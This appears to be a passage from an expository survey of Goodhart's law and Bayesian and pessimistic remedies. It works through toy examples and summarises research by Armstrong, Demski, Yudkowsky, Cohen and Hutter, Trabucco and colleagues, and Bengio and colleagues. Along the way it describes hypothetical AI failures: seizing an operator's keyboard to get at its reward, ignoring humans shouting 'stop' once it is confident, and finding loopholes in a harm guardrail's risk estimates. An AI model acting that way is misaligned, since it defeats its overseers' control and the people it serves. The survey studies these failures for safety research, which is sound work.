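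This adds something to the argument, which still depends mostly on the theorem that omitted features go to their minimum. Neth replaces the claim of unlimited loss with a condition that people can judge case by case, using only a ranking of states from better to worse. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for their having no significance.

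Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommendation platform doesn't satisfy it, because V can exceed its starting value of 16 even when diversity or well-being is 0. If either one is 0 and the other three attributes are at about 5.8, V is 17.3. Maximizing the proxy still does harm, because it drives both omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, to 0.

Neth's results, like the theorem they build on, concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm comes. He mostly leaves uncertainty aside, so his paper gives reasons to expect a break but doesn't examine whether a posterior could predict it.

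Strong optimization is also harmless in some cases, such as the jointly normal one. The AISC team varied the shape of the distributions of V and of the error, and found that the expected V rose without limit except for certain combinations of tails. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm disappears if the optimizer can hold every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, because any gain in U is then an equal gain in V. They expect this to be hard in practice, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown.

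They also show that small increases in U from the starting point always increase V if the proxy counts the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. This fits the common experience that a sensible measure works well when people first use it. But the guarantee covers only a neighborhood of the starting point, and success there is poor evidence about what happens beyond it. On the recommendation platform, an observer whose records stop at U = 7.5 has seen every unit of U add exactly one unit of V, which is also what the records would show if the two always rose together.

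## The reply that doubt about the model can be built into the prior

A Bayesian can answer that the chooser in the example with the break at U = 6 had a bad prior. By using U/2 for every option, the chooser treated a break as impossible, and someone who has seen only ordinary options can't justify being that sure. On this view, the chooser should give a break some probability and then maximize expected value as before.

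Let q be the chooser's probability that options with U above 6 are worth −10. With probability 1 − q, the usual link holds everywhere. The best of a million options has a score of about 6.88, so its posterior mean is

(1 − q) × 3.44 − q × 10 = 3.44 − 13.44q.

Among a million options there is almost always one just below 6, and its posterior mean is about 3.0 whether or not there is a break. The chooser prefers that option once q exceeds 0.44/13.44, or about 3.3%. It then gets 3.0 instead of −10 if the break is real, and 0.44 less than it otherwise would if there is no break.

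The worse the possible outcome, the less doubt the chooser needs to turn an option down. If options scoring above 6 might be worth −100, a q of about 0.4% is enough, and if they might be worth −1,000, about 0.04% is enough. A stronger search raises the required q, but slowly. The best of a billion options scores about 8.6, and the chooser would need a q of about 9% to turn it down if it might be worth −10.

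### Why ordinary observations leave q unchanged

The difficulty is choosing q, because observations below U = 6 can't change it. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of a break by the probability of that observation if there is a break, divided by its probability if there isn't. Below U = 6 the two hypotheses predict exactly the same thing, so this ratio is always 1. Two choosers who start with q at 2% and 5% will still be at 2% and 5% after ten thousand such observations. The first will then take the top option and get −10, and the second will get 3.0.

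Seeing the true value of one option above 6 would settle the matter, but ordinary samples rarely contain one. The data therefore cannot outweigh a rough prior here, though people often excuse such a prior on the grounds that the data eventually will.

The chooser doesn't have to know where a break would be, but the choice can then depend on very fine details of the prior. Suppose the highest score among the ordinary options was 4.6. Beyond that, the chooser expects a break at a constant rate of h per unit of U, with everything past the break worth −10. The probability that the link still holds at a score of U is e^(−h(U − 4.6)), so the posterior mean is

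(U/2 + 10) × e^(−h(U − 4.6)) − 10,

which peaks at U = 1/h − 20. If h is 3.9%, the peak is at about 5.6, and the chooser gets 2.8. If h is 3.8%, the peak is at about 6.3, just past the real break, and the chooser gets −10. No observation below 4.6 favors one of these rates over the other.

The reply works much better against catastrophic breaks. If the options past the break are worth −1,000, any h above about 0.05% keeps the chooser at 4.6 or below, so almost any serious doubt is enough. But the chooser then also turns down every higher option when the link would have held.

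Evidence about q would have to come from outside the ordinary observations, for example from how often similar proxies have failed under strong optimization.

### Armstrong's case for representing all uncertainty

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) makes the Bayesian reply for AI systems whose designers cannot fully define what they want. When designers forbid a particular bad action, the AI tends to choose a plan that narrowly avoids it and is otherwise the same. Armstrong thinks the designers can avoid this if the AI treats the prohibition as information about what they value and correctly allows for how narrow and overconfident their thinking was.

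His example is a robot crossing a grid. It loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach its goal and 100 points for running over a baby. With only these penalties, the robot spares the baby but crushes vases, which people also valued. Armstrong's improved robot generalizes from labeled examples and concludes that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. Its best route takes nine turns and runs over two objects of unknown value, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

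The robot can also correct for human overconfidence. Suppose people really value one object in three but first estimate one in twelve. They raise the estimate to one in nine after some accidents, then to one in six after repeated reminders that they underestimate, and they stop there. The robot can see that their corrections have always been too small and go directly to one in three. The old route then has an expected score of about −15.7, so the robot switches to a route that risks only one object.

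This answers the question of where q could come from, because people's past errors are evidence about their present ones. It works when the robot has seen people make and correct the same kind of error. Armstrong recognizes that there are other kinds, and that the AI would need a model rich enough to include them all. He leaves open whether there is human uncertainty that the AI's model could not include. Still, he concludes that if we account properly for all our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

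The decision theorist Wei Dai asked in a comment how the AI would discover an uncertainty that the designers had left out. If a certain kind of computation is terrible, but the designers gave it a value of 0 and expressed no doubt about that value, the AI believes with probability 1 that the value is 0. Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped, and that his main point was that Goodhart's law can be defeated in certain circumstances.

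He has also argued that some behavior that looks like a Goodhart failure is optimal. In his example, a robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. It gives a probability of 50.1% to the hypothesis that people want it on the left and 49.9% to the hypothesis that they want it on the right, and it cannot learn more. It goes left and stays there forever, even though the other hypothesis is almost as likely. Someone who wants the robot on the right, but doesn't yet know which hypothesis it will find more probable, would also choose the policy of committing to one side. If the chances are even, this person can expect the robot to spend half its time on the right under that policy. A robot that kept walking back and forth would spend half its time on the middle square and only a quarter on the right.

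Armstrong infers that people fear such outcomes because they know things about their values that the example leaves out. The true values may be complex, in which case a prior that favors simple hypotheses gives them too little weight. They may also be harder to satisfy than the alternatives, or have diminishing returns, so the first hour on the right is worth more than the thousandth. He thinks there is no reason for undue fear if the prior includes all of this. The hardest part, in his view, is probably making sure that the true values are not unfairly penalized.

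### Mixtures and outvoted hypotheses

Demski wrote *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* partly in response to Armstrong. He first asks why a mixture of flawed proxies should be safe to optimize if each one is unsafe. Averaging several functions that are not quite right gives another function that is not quite right. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

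In the example with the break, a chooser with q = 2% predicts 3.17 for the top option instead of 3.44. The option is worth −10, so doubt reduces the error from 13.4 to 13.2 but doesn't change the choice. With q = 5%, the prediction falls below 3.0 and the chooser avoids the option. A mixture can therefore be much safer than its parts. Demski's intuition doesn't rule this out, but it does show that including some doubt doesn't guarantee safety.

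Demski accepts that maximizing expected value would be justified if the prior exactly expressed the chooser's uncertainty. But a designer who writes down a prior for a machine can only hope that it is good enough. A natural test is whether the prior gives the true hypothesis a reasonable probability. He argues that passing this test guarantees very little unless that probability is above one half.

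Suppose each hypothesis about V is scaled so that its worst outcome has value 0 and its best has value 1, and the true hypothesis has probability w. The truly best outcome then has an expected value of at least w, because its value under every other hypothesis is at least 0. A truly worst outcome has an expected value of at most 1 − w. The chooser will therefore never pick a worst outcome if w is above one half, but may well do so if w is 40%. In that case, an outcome with value 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others has an expected value of 0.6, so it beats a compromise with value 0.55 under every hypothesis.

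Demski notes that this is a worst case. Hypotheses that are probable because they fit human behavior should agree about many things, which makes it harder to do well on most of them while doing terribly on one. He doesn't think this agreement is quite enough, because the search is for unusual options, where the hypotheses disagree most.

### Whether steep losses protect the true values

Armstrong replied in a comment that the one-half threshold applies only if the true values are roughly linear in resources. If value drops steeply when a key ingredient is lost, as many people believe about human values, the chooser will not sacrifice that ingredient for moderate gains elsewhere.

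The effect can be large. Suppose two hypotheses compete for a fixed stock of resources and the true one has a probability of only 10%. If both hypotheses value their share x in the same way, maximizing expected value gives the true one the following share:

| Value of a share x | Share for the true hypothesis |
|---|---|
| x | 0% |
| √x | 1.2% |
| ln x | 10% |
| −1/x | 25% |

The true hypothesis gets nothing if values are linear, but it gets a share at least equal to its probability if values plunge as the share approaches 0.

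The protection depends on how the hypotheses are scaled, though. If the true hypothesis values a share x at ln x and the rival values its own share at 1,000 times its size, the true one gets only about 0.01%. Armstrong recommends rescaling the hypotheses to prevent this, but acknowledges that every standard method introduces small distortions.

The chooser must also know about the steep losses. Armstrong said the designers need to include this information to have any chance of defeating Goodhart's law. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary but wasn't sure he wanted to make one about resources. Armstrong explained that "resources" was shorthand for the claim that the best account of human values is close to a minimum over several features, so a surplus of one cannot make up for the lack of another.

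Demski mentions another way to get this protection, which is to maximize the weighted product of the hypotheses' ratings instead of their weighted average. Each rating is raised to the power of its hypothesis's probability, so a rating of 0 from any hypothesis with nonzero probability makes the whole product 0. This is equivalent to maximizing the weighted average of ln(rating), so the decision rule supplies the steep losses even if the hypotheses lack them. Demski suspects that the proposal has problems. One is that even an absurd hypothesis can rule out an outcome by rating it 0.

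### Whether an uncertain agent would ask first

Another commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* thought that an uncertain agent would ask before doing anything drastic. If a plan would be very bad under even one plausible hypothesis, information about that plan is valuable, so the agent has a reason to consult its overseer. The agent would ask fewer questions about familiar plans, because the hypotheses mostly agree about them. The commenter compared the prior to a net that starts wide enough to contain the true values and tightens with each answer.

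In the example with the break, suppose the chooser could learn the true value of one option above 6 before deciding. With q = 10%, the chooser would otherwise settle for 3.0. The information raises the expected result to 0.9 × 3.44 + 0.1 × 3.0, or about 3.4, a gain of 0.4. Learning the value first is also much better than ignoring the risk.

With q = 0.1%, however, the same answer is worth only about 0.013, and the chooser won't ask if asking would lose it more than that. With q = 0, the answer is worth nothing. Whether an agent asks therefore depends on the same prior that asking is supposed to correct. In Wei Dai's example, the designers set a value to 0 without any doubt, so the agent would never ask about it.

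The commenter suggested a way to handle hypotheses missing from the prior. In his example, someone caring for a pet alien thinks of an unusual treat that, according to the leading theories, the alien would love. Before offering it, a reasonably paranoid owner would try to construct a new theory that fits all the observations and on which the treat kills the alien. The commenter also pointed out that the true values need not be in the prior, as long as some hypothesis in it rules out everything that the true values would rule out. Demski found that idea interesting and thought it might be possible to formalize it.

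Demski replies that the agent should eventually stop asking questions, because no agent should use unlimited resources to gather information, such as a galaxy's worth to learn ever finer details of human preferences. At some point, the available evidence may also be unable to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. The agent then optimizes as hard as it can for the mixture that is left, and Demski sees no reason why the best plans would be familiar ones. There are far more unfamiliar plans, and some of them may rate extraordinarily high under most of the hypotheses. A hypothesis that rates such a plan very poorly may remain in the mixture but be outweighed by the others.

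The commenter was inclined to say that a well-calibrated agent with no more questions should simply maximize expected value. He also considered a more cautious design that rejects any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some threshold, though he disliked having to choose the two numbers arbitrarily. Demski thought the case for maximizing expected value was unclear in a matter where one would want it to be clear, but he did not claim that doing so was wrong.

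### When every hypothesis is false

All of this assumes that the prior contains the truth, or something close enough to it. Demski objects that Bayesian methods usually need realizability (the truth being in the prior) for their strong guarantees. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of the world cannot count on realizability, because the agent is smaller than the world and so cannot store a complete and accurate model of it.

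Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary. His own research achieves it by defining human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so the correct answer is among the hypotheses by definition. This requires a set of hypotheses large enough to leave nothing out. Demski preferred a theory that works without realizability, partly because he doubts that people have an exact utility function for any procedure to find.

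A Bayesian still has one guarantee about log loss, which is the sum of −ln(probability assigned) over the outcomes that occur. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of p, the Bayesian's total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most ln(1/p), however long the sequence and whatever the truth, because the Bayesian always gives a sequence at least p times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. For p = 1%, the limit is about 4.6.

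This limits bad predictions but not bad results. A chooser with q = 1% takes the top option, expects about 3.3 and gets −10. If every value in the example were a thousand times larger, the chooser would make the same choice with the same excess log loss, but the damage would be a thousand times greater. The chooser learns from the mistake, since q is close to 100% afterward, and that is good enough when the damage from the first mistake is tolerable.

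Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and the posterior may oscillate forever. Decades earlier, the statistician Robert Berk had proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. That set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several values when the model is incorrect, and the posterior need not settle on one of them.

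For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by several dozen or more, which makes the Bayesian practically certain of one of the two false hypotheses. With enough further flips, the Bayesian will become just as certain of the other.

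In many models there is a single best hypothesis and the posterior does settle on it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show under general conditions that the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the one that produced the data. This is sensible for prediction, since it gives the Bayesian the least bad approximation available. But the approximation is least bad for the data that the Bayesian observes. The set that Berk describes depends on the model, the values that the prior allows and the actual distribution of the observations, and not on the options that a later search will find.

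This can be worse than if the data had no effect. Suppose the chooser gives two hypotheses a probability of 50% each. On the first, V averages U/2 everywhere, which is exactly right below 6 and badly wrong above it. On the second, V averages 0.45U below 6 and −10 above it, which is right about the break but slightly wrong about the slope. Given U, V has a variance of one half, so each ordinary observation favors the first hypothesis by an average of 0.005 in log odds. After 1,000 observations the average shift is 5, which reduces the probability of the second hypothesis from 50% to about 0.7%.

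That is well below the roughly 3.3% needed to keep the chooser from taking the top option. The chooser began with ample doubt but lost it by learning about something else. A Bayesian would rightly point out that a prior that let the slope and the break vary separately would solve the problem in this case. But in general, the designer has to foresee which features of the hypotheses the data might wrongly tie together.

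### Selection against the prior

Small gaps in a prior may matter even if they are rare, as Demski and Garrabrant's question about proposals optimized to look good under a prior suggests. The chooser takes the option with the highest posterior mean, so the search favors dangerous options that the prior doesn't account for.

Suppose that the prior gives 90% of the bad options above U = 6 their correct value of −10, but the chooser still values the other 10% at U/2. A million options include about 11 with scores above 6, so on average the chooser overvalues about 1.1 of them. The chance that it overvalues at least one is about 67%, and it will then pick such an option, because the predicted value is higher than that of any option below 6. With ten million options, this is almost certain. The prior therefore has to improve as the search becomes stronger. To keep the risk at 1%, it would have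 to give the correct value to about 99.9% of the bad options in a search of a million and 99.99% in a search of ten million.

In *Goodhart's Curse*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to moral uncertainty. He considers an AI that is uncertain about its goal and cautious about actions that might be bad. Its designers give it a formal rule for working out what humans value, but the AI can only roughly estimate what the rule will yield. They hope it will be uncertain exactly where its current estimate differs from what people value. But the AI's uncertainty is about the result of the rule, and the rule may be wrong. Its estimated uncertainty is therefore only a proxy for its real error, and a strong search will find the cases where it is confident and mistaken.

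Yudkowsky expects this to get worse as the AI learns more. Suppose the rule defines human values in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats human speech as evidence and listens when someone warns it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and works out that, according to the rule, the best action is to feed people heroin. It now has no uncertainty about the rule's result, so it no longer treats people shouting "stop" as evidence.

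Making the uncertainty permanent would not obviously help. If no evidence could reduce it, the AI would have no reason to learn from people's objections. An AI cautious enough never to underestimate the danger might never act, and its programmers would be tempted to add exceptions for cases that seemed safe. The search would then select for flaws in the exceptions. The argument is qualitative and doesn't establish how often such flaws exist or how bad they are. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has yet specified exactly when the curse applies.

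The AI Safety Camp team argues that adding doubt about the prior itself leads to a regress. An agent that cannot access the ideal beliefs must maximize expected value under approximate ones, which are a proxy. It could form a probability distribution over how its beliefs might be wrong, but that distribution would also be approximate, so the same problem would return one level higher. The team hopes that the first level of Bayesian reasoning reduces the harm but doubts that further levels add anything, because the approximate beliefs should already include everything the agent knows.

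For a single decision, the arithmetic supports them. Suppose the chooser thinks q is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The posterior mean is linear in q, so only the average of the two values matters. The chooser therefore takes the top option, just as someone sure that q is 3% would.

### Inverse Reward Design

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed Inverse Reward Design, a method that makes an agent's doubt depend on how its proxy was designed. Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind and check that it leads to good behavior there. The agent should therefore trust the reward function in those situations and not assume that it was meant for others.

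The method treats the proxy reward as evidence about the true reward. It assumes a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behavior it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward. The probability of a proxy given a true reward is proportional to e^(βR), where R is the true reward earned in the training environment by an agent that optimizes the proxy, and β measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

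The paper's main example is a robot that must reach a destination across grass and dirt. The designer has not thought of lava, and the training environment contains none. The true reward for crossing lava therefore does not affect how well the proxy performs in training. This means the proxy carries no information about that reward, and the posterior for it is as wide as the prior. An agent that took the proxy literally would instead be certain of the reward for crossing lava.

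But doubt alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose a shortcut over three squares of lava saves the robot 2 points, and each square is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, with the same value for all three. The expected value of the lava is 0, so the shortcut is better by 2 points on average, and a robot that maximizes expected value would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot risk-averse. It draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The shortcut could lose the robot a net 28 points, so it goes around the lava.

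Risk aversion isn't always necessary. In the example with the break, a chooser who ignored the proxy above 6 would value those options at the prior mean of 0 and prefer one just below 6, worth about 3. The commenter who favored asking first similarly suggested that an agent should assume unfamiliar options are average until it has good evidence otherwise. That assumption works in the example with the break because the option's whole value is in doubt and a better-than-average alternative is available. The lava route is different because most of its value is known and favorable, and only one component is uncertain.

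A Bayesian could also keep the robot off the lava without risk aversion, with a prior on which unfamiliar terrain is bad on average. With an average of −1 per square, the shortcut would lose 3 points to save 2. But the designer would have to know that unfamiliar things tend to be harmful and roughly by how much, and the training environment provides no evidence about either.

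## The reply that the prior should be pessimistic about unseen regions

The pessimistic reply generalizes the prior that would keep the robot off the lava. The chooser assumes that unfamiliar options are bad until it has evidence that they are good. Shrinkage then helps outside the ordinary range too. The chooser has almost no evidence about an option unlike any it has seen, so its estimate of that option's value shrinks almost all the way to the prior mean. If that mean is low, a familiar option will have the highest estimate.

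With a pessimistic prior, the designer doesn't need to know where the proxy fails or why. But someone still has to decide what makes an option unfamiliar and how low to set the default value for unfamiliar options.

### Estimates that return to the prior mean

A linear model does the opposite of what this policy requires. In the example with the break at U = 6, it extended its trend into the region without data.

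A Gaussian process behaves differently. It is a prior over whole functions that treats the values of any group of options as jointly normal, with correlations that usually fade as the options get further apart. In a common version, two options at a distance d have a correlation of

ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the resemblance fades. Suppose that every option has a prior mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and that the chooser has observed one option without noise and found its value to be y. The estimate for another option is

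m + ρ(y − m),

and its standard deviation is s√(1 − ρ²).

If ℓ is 1 and the other option is 3 units away, ρ is e^(−4.5), or about 0.011. The estimate is therefore about 99% prior mean and 1% observation. If the known option is worth 3, the results are:

| Prior mean m | Estimate 3 units away | Which option looks better |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9.86 | The known one |
| 0 | 0.03 | The known one |
| 5 | 4.98 | The unknown one |

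The estimate exceeds y by (1 − ρ)(m − y), so at any distance the chooser prefers the unknown option exactly when m is above y. A Gaussian process shrinks its estimates toward the prior mean, so it is pessimistic about unseen regions only if the designer sets that mean low.

In the example with the break, suppose the chooser knows only that options with scores of 3 and 4 are worth 1.5 and 2 on average. A line through these points predicts a value of about 3.4 for the highest-scoring of a million options, which has a score of 6.9. A Gaussian process with ℓ = 1 and m = 0 predicts about 0.03 for the same option. Its estimates peak at about 2.0 near a score of 3.8, so the chooser picks an option there and gets 1.9 instead of −10. The chooser also misses the options with scores just below 6, which are worth 3.0.

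This caution comes from the choice of covariance, not from the data. Bayesian regression with a straight line is also a Gaussian process, but its covariance doesn't fade with distance. Both models fit the two observations perfectly, so the choice between them is another prior assumption about the region the chooser hasn't seen.

### Lower confidence bounds and maxmin choice

A chooser can also be pessimistic without a low prior mean if it ranks options by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus κ times its standard deviation. In the last row of the table, suppose s = 2 and κ = 2. The unknown option's bound is then 4.98 − 4, or about 1, while the known option's stays at 3 because the chooser has no uncertainty about it. The chooser therefore picks the known option even though the prior mean was too high. With κ = 0.5, the unknown option's bound would be about 4, and the chooser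 would take it.

The bound only covers uncertainty that the model represents. In the example with the break, suppose the chooser fits a line to 1,000 ordinary options. The standard error for the average value at a score of 6.9 is then about 0.11. Subtracting two standard errors from the estimate gives 3.2, compared with about 2.8 for an option that scores just below 6, so the chooser still takes the top option and gets −10.

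Another kind of pessimism replaces the single prior with a set of priors. The chooser scores each option by its lowest expected value under any prior in the set, then picks the option with the highest score. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed which preferences lead to this rule. One of their axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either red or black might have no chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 50% chance whatever the urn contains.

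Another axiom requires that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies the axioms, together with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, exactly when they are a maxmin chooser for some set of priors.

This rule avoids the regress that the AI Safety Camp team described. The Bayesian who thought the probability q of a break was either 1% or 5% averaged the two and took the top option. A maxmin chooser with both priors in the set uses 5%, which makes the top option worth 2.8, and prefers the option just below 6. But if the set contained only values of q up to 2%, the maxmin chooser would take the top option too. The theorem derives the set from the person's preferences, so it doesn't specify which priors a designer should include.

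### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the evidence to choose the set of models. Their agent starts with a prior over a countable collection of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions. At each step, the agent adds models to the set, most probable first, until their total posterior probability reaches β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. Raising β adds less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

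An agent like this would rarely explore, so it also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible.

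Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world model. The constant c compares the true model with a spoiled copy of it, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. It is the copy's prior probability divided by that of the true model.

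Until E happens, the two models predict the same things, so no observation can change the ratio between their probabilities. This is why ordinary observations could not raise q, and it also means that they can never remove the agent's doubt about E. If β is high enough, the spoiled copy always stays in the set. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or leaves the choice to the mentor.

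The designers need a great deal of pessimism, though they don't have to describe E or even recognize it. If the spoiled copy's prior probability, c w, is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor could greatly raise the probability of the true model. This wouldn't change c, which depends on how much less plausible the copy was than the true model at the start.

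The theorem again assumes realizability, meaning that the true world is in the agent's collection of models. That collection must contain every model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must fit within related limits. Preventing a catastrophe altogether also requires a mentor who won't cause it. Cohen and Hutter describe an ideal agent and acknowledge that its calculations are intractable except with very simple collections of models.

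They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. In one example, it does better. Heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, and the proofs don't indicate how long the agent takes to get there.

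In the same paper, Cohen and Hutter informally apply the idea to proxies. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its reward is the number an operator types at a keyboard or the operator's actual satisfaction. A standard Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that includes both models judges this plan by the second model, under which seizing the keyboard is worth little. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they say reassuring arguments need more rigor than worrying ones.

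### Learned models that expect the worst of the search

A practical version of pessimism comes from engineering design. A designer has records of past designs and their measured quality, cannot test new ones, and wants a better design than any in the records. The usual method trains a neural network to predict quality and then improves a design by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing it in the direction that most increases the prediction. This tends to produce designs that exploit the network's errors. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to expect this. During training they run the same kind of search against the network and collect the designs it finds. They then minimize

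½ × (mean squared error on the records) + α × (mean prediction for designs the search finds − mean prediction for recorded designs).

The second term lowers the predictions for designs the search would reach and raises them for recorded designs, which adds pessimism without an explicit measure of uncertainty. If α is too small, the predictions may still be too high, and if it is too large, the optimizer never leaves the recorded designs.

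Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their true average quality. The proof assumes a limit on how fast true quality can change with the design, which rules out a sudden drop like the one at U = 6. The guarantee also covers only searches of the length used in training. Both the training search and the final one take 50 steps, so the method limits how far the optimizer can go as well as lowering predictions.

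They tested it on seven tasks, including proteins, DNA sequences, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true quality of the best one, averaged over eight trials. After normalization, the averages over the seven tasks were:

| Search by gradient ascent on | Average score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.750 |
| The lowest prediction of several networks | 0.829 |
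| The mean prediction of several networks | 0.852 |
| A conservative model | 0.985 |

Only the conservative models beat the best recorded design on every task. For an ant-like robot body, the best design in the records scored 0.565. Gradient ascent on an ordinary network scored 0.293, and using the lowest prediction of several networks raised the score only to 0.479. The lowest prediction is also a pessimistic estimate, but networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake, and then even the lowest prediction is too high. On one DNA task, the ordinary network scored higher than the conservative model, 0.977 to 0.945, but the difference was about as large as the variation between trials.

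These results support pessimism in problems where a search can easily leave the range of valid designs. But only the best of 128 proposals counts toward the score, so the other 127 could be useless without lowering it. Someone who must act on a single proposal, or who could suffer serious harm from a bad one, would need to know how bad the others were.

### A guardrail for harmful actions

Pessimism can also apply to harm alone, leaving the rest of an agent's values unchanged. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that rejects any action whose probability of harm might exceed a threshold. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee averaged its predictions, the other members could outvote that one, just as the other hypotheses in a mixture can outvote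 a true hypothesis about values, but the committee's highest prediction of harm cannot be below the correct one.

Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the guardrail uses only a selected set. A theory is included if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all more probable theories. A smaller α lets in more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest prediction of harm in the set is at least the true probability of harm for every action at all times. The proof requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability, but it allows the data distribution to change, which matters when an agent's own choices affect what it sees.

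They tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Ten hidden binary digits determine the average rewards, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. All 1,024 combinations are equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1 because it rejected few actions. At large values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

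The calculations in this game were exact, which they could not be for a powerful AI system. In a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one of the paper's co-authors agreed that obtaining the oracle, the system that supplies the posterior, is the hard part. Bengio is more hopeful in a summary reproduced in the same post. He expects estimates of the posterior to approach the correct figures as computing power grows, which could improve safety. More computing power would reduce errors of calculation, but it cannot add a theory that the prior leaves out. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

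### Dangerous options that look familiar

All these methods need some way to tell which options are unfamiliar, but a dangerous option can look ordinary. The scout could have spotted the danger from Robert Wadlow's height alone, but a man of 6′8″ with the same disorder would be in the middle of the list. A scout who measures distance only by height would place him right next to several good players.

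A Gaussian process can be very confident about a dangerous option that resembles a known one. With ℓ = 1, an option 0.1 units from a known one has a correlation of 0.995 with it, so the estimate is almost the known value and the standard deviation is only a tenth of s. If the danger depends on a feature that the distance leaves out, neither a low prior mean nor a lower confidence bound will do much to prevent the mistake. A strong search makes the mistake more likely, because dangerous options that look familiar keep their high estimates while unfamiliar ones lose theirs.

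Adding features can also make ordinary options look unfamiliar. Suppose ordinary options differ in ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two of them averages 20, which with ℓ = 1 gives a correlation of e^(−10), or about 0.00005. A typical ordinary option would be unfamiliar even to a chooser who had already seen another one. A longer length scale would fix this, but it would also make dangerous options look more familiar. The designer therefore has to know which features matter, which is part of the knowledge the pessimistic prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

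Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this difficulty because it compares complete world models instead of distances. Its spoiled copies cover every event that fits the computing limits, whether or not it resembles anything familiar. But because the copies cover so much, the agent needs an extreme β, and nobody can run it on a realistic problem.

### Safety and inaction

A prior pessimistic enough to be safe may rule out every new action. In the example with the break, the loss is modest. A chooser who treats everything above a score of 4.6 as bad gets 2.3, which is 0.7 less than the best safe option and 1.1 less than the top option would give if there were no break. That loss is small compared with the −10 it avoids. But if the break's true probability is only 1%, the top option is worth 3.3 on average, so a chooser who always stays at 4.6 loses about 1 point per decision. Pessimism protects against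 a wrong prior, so it only lowers the average result of a chooser whose prior was right.

A pessimistic prior gives up more when all the benefit lies outside the ordinary range, as in a search for a new kind of drug. An older method maximized the worst possible return, and Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which this extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, because some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful however much data the system has. Yudkowsky's warning that a search will next exploit exceptions to a cautious rule also applies here.

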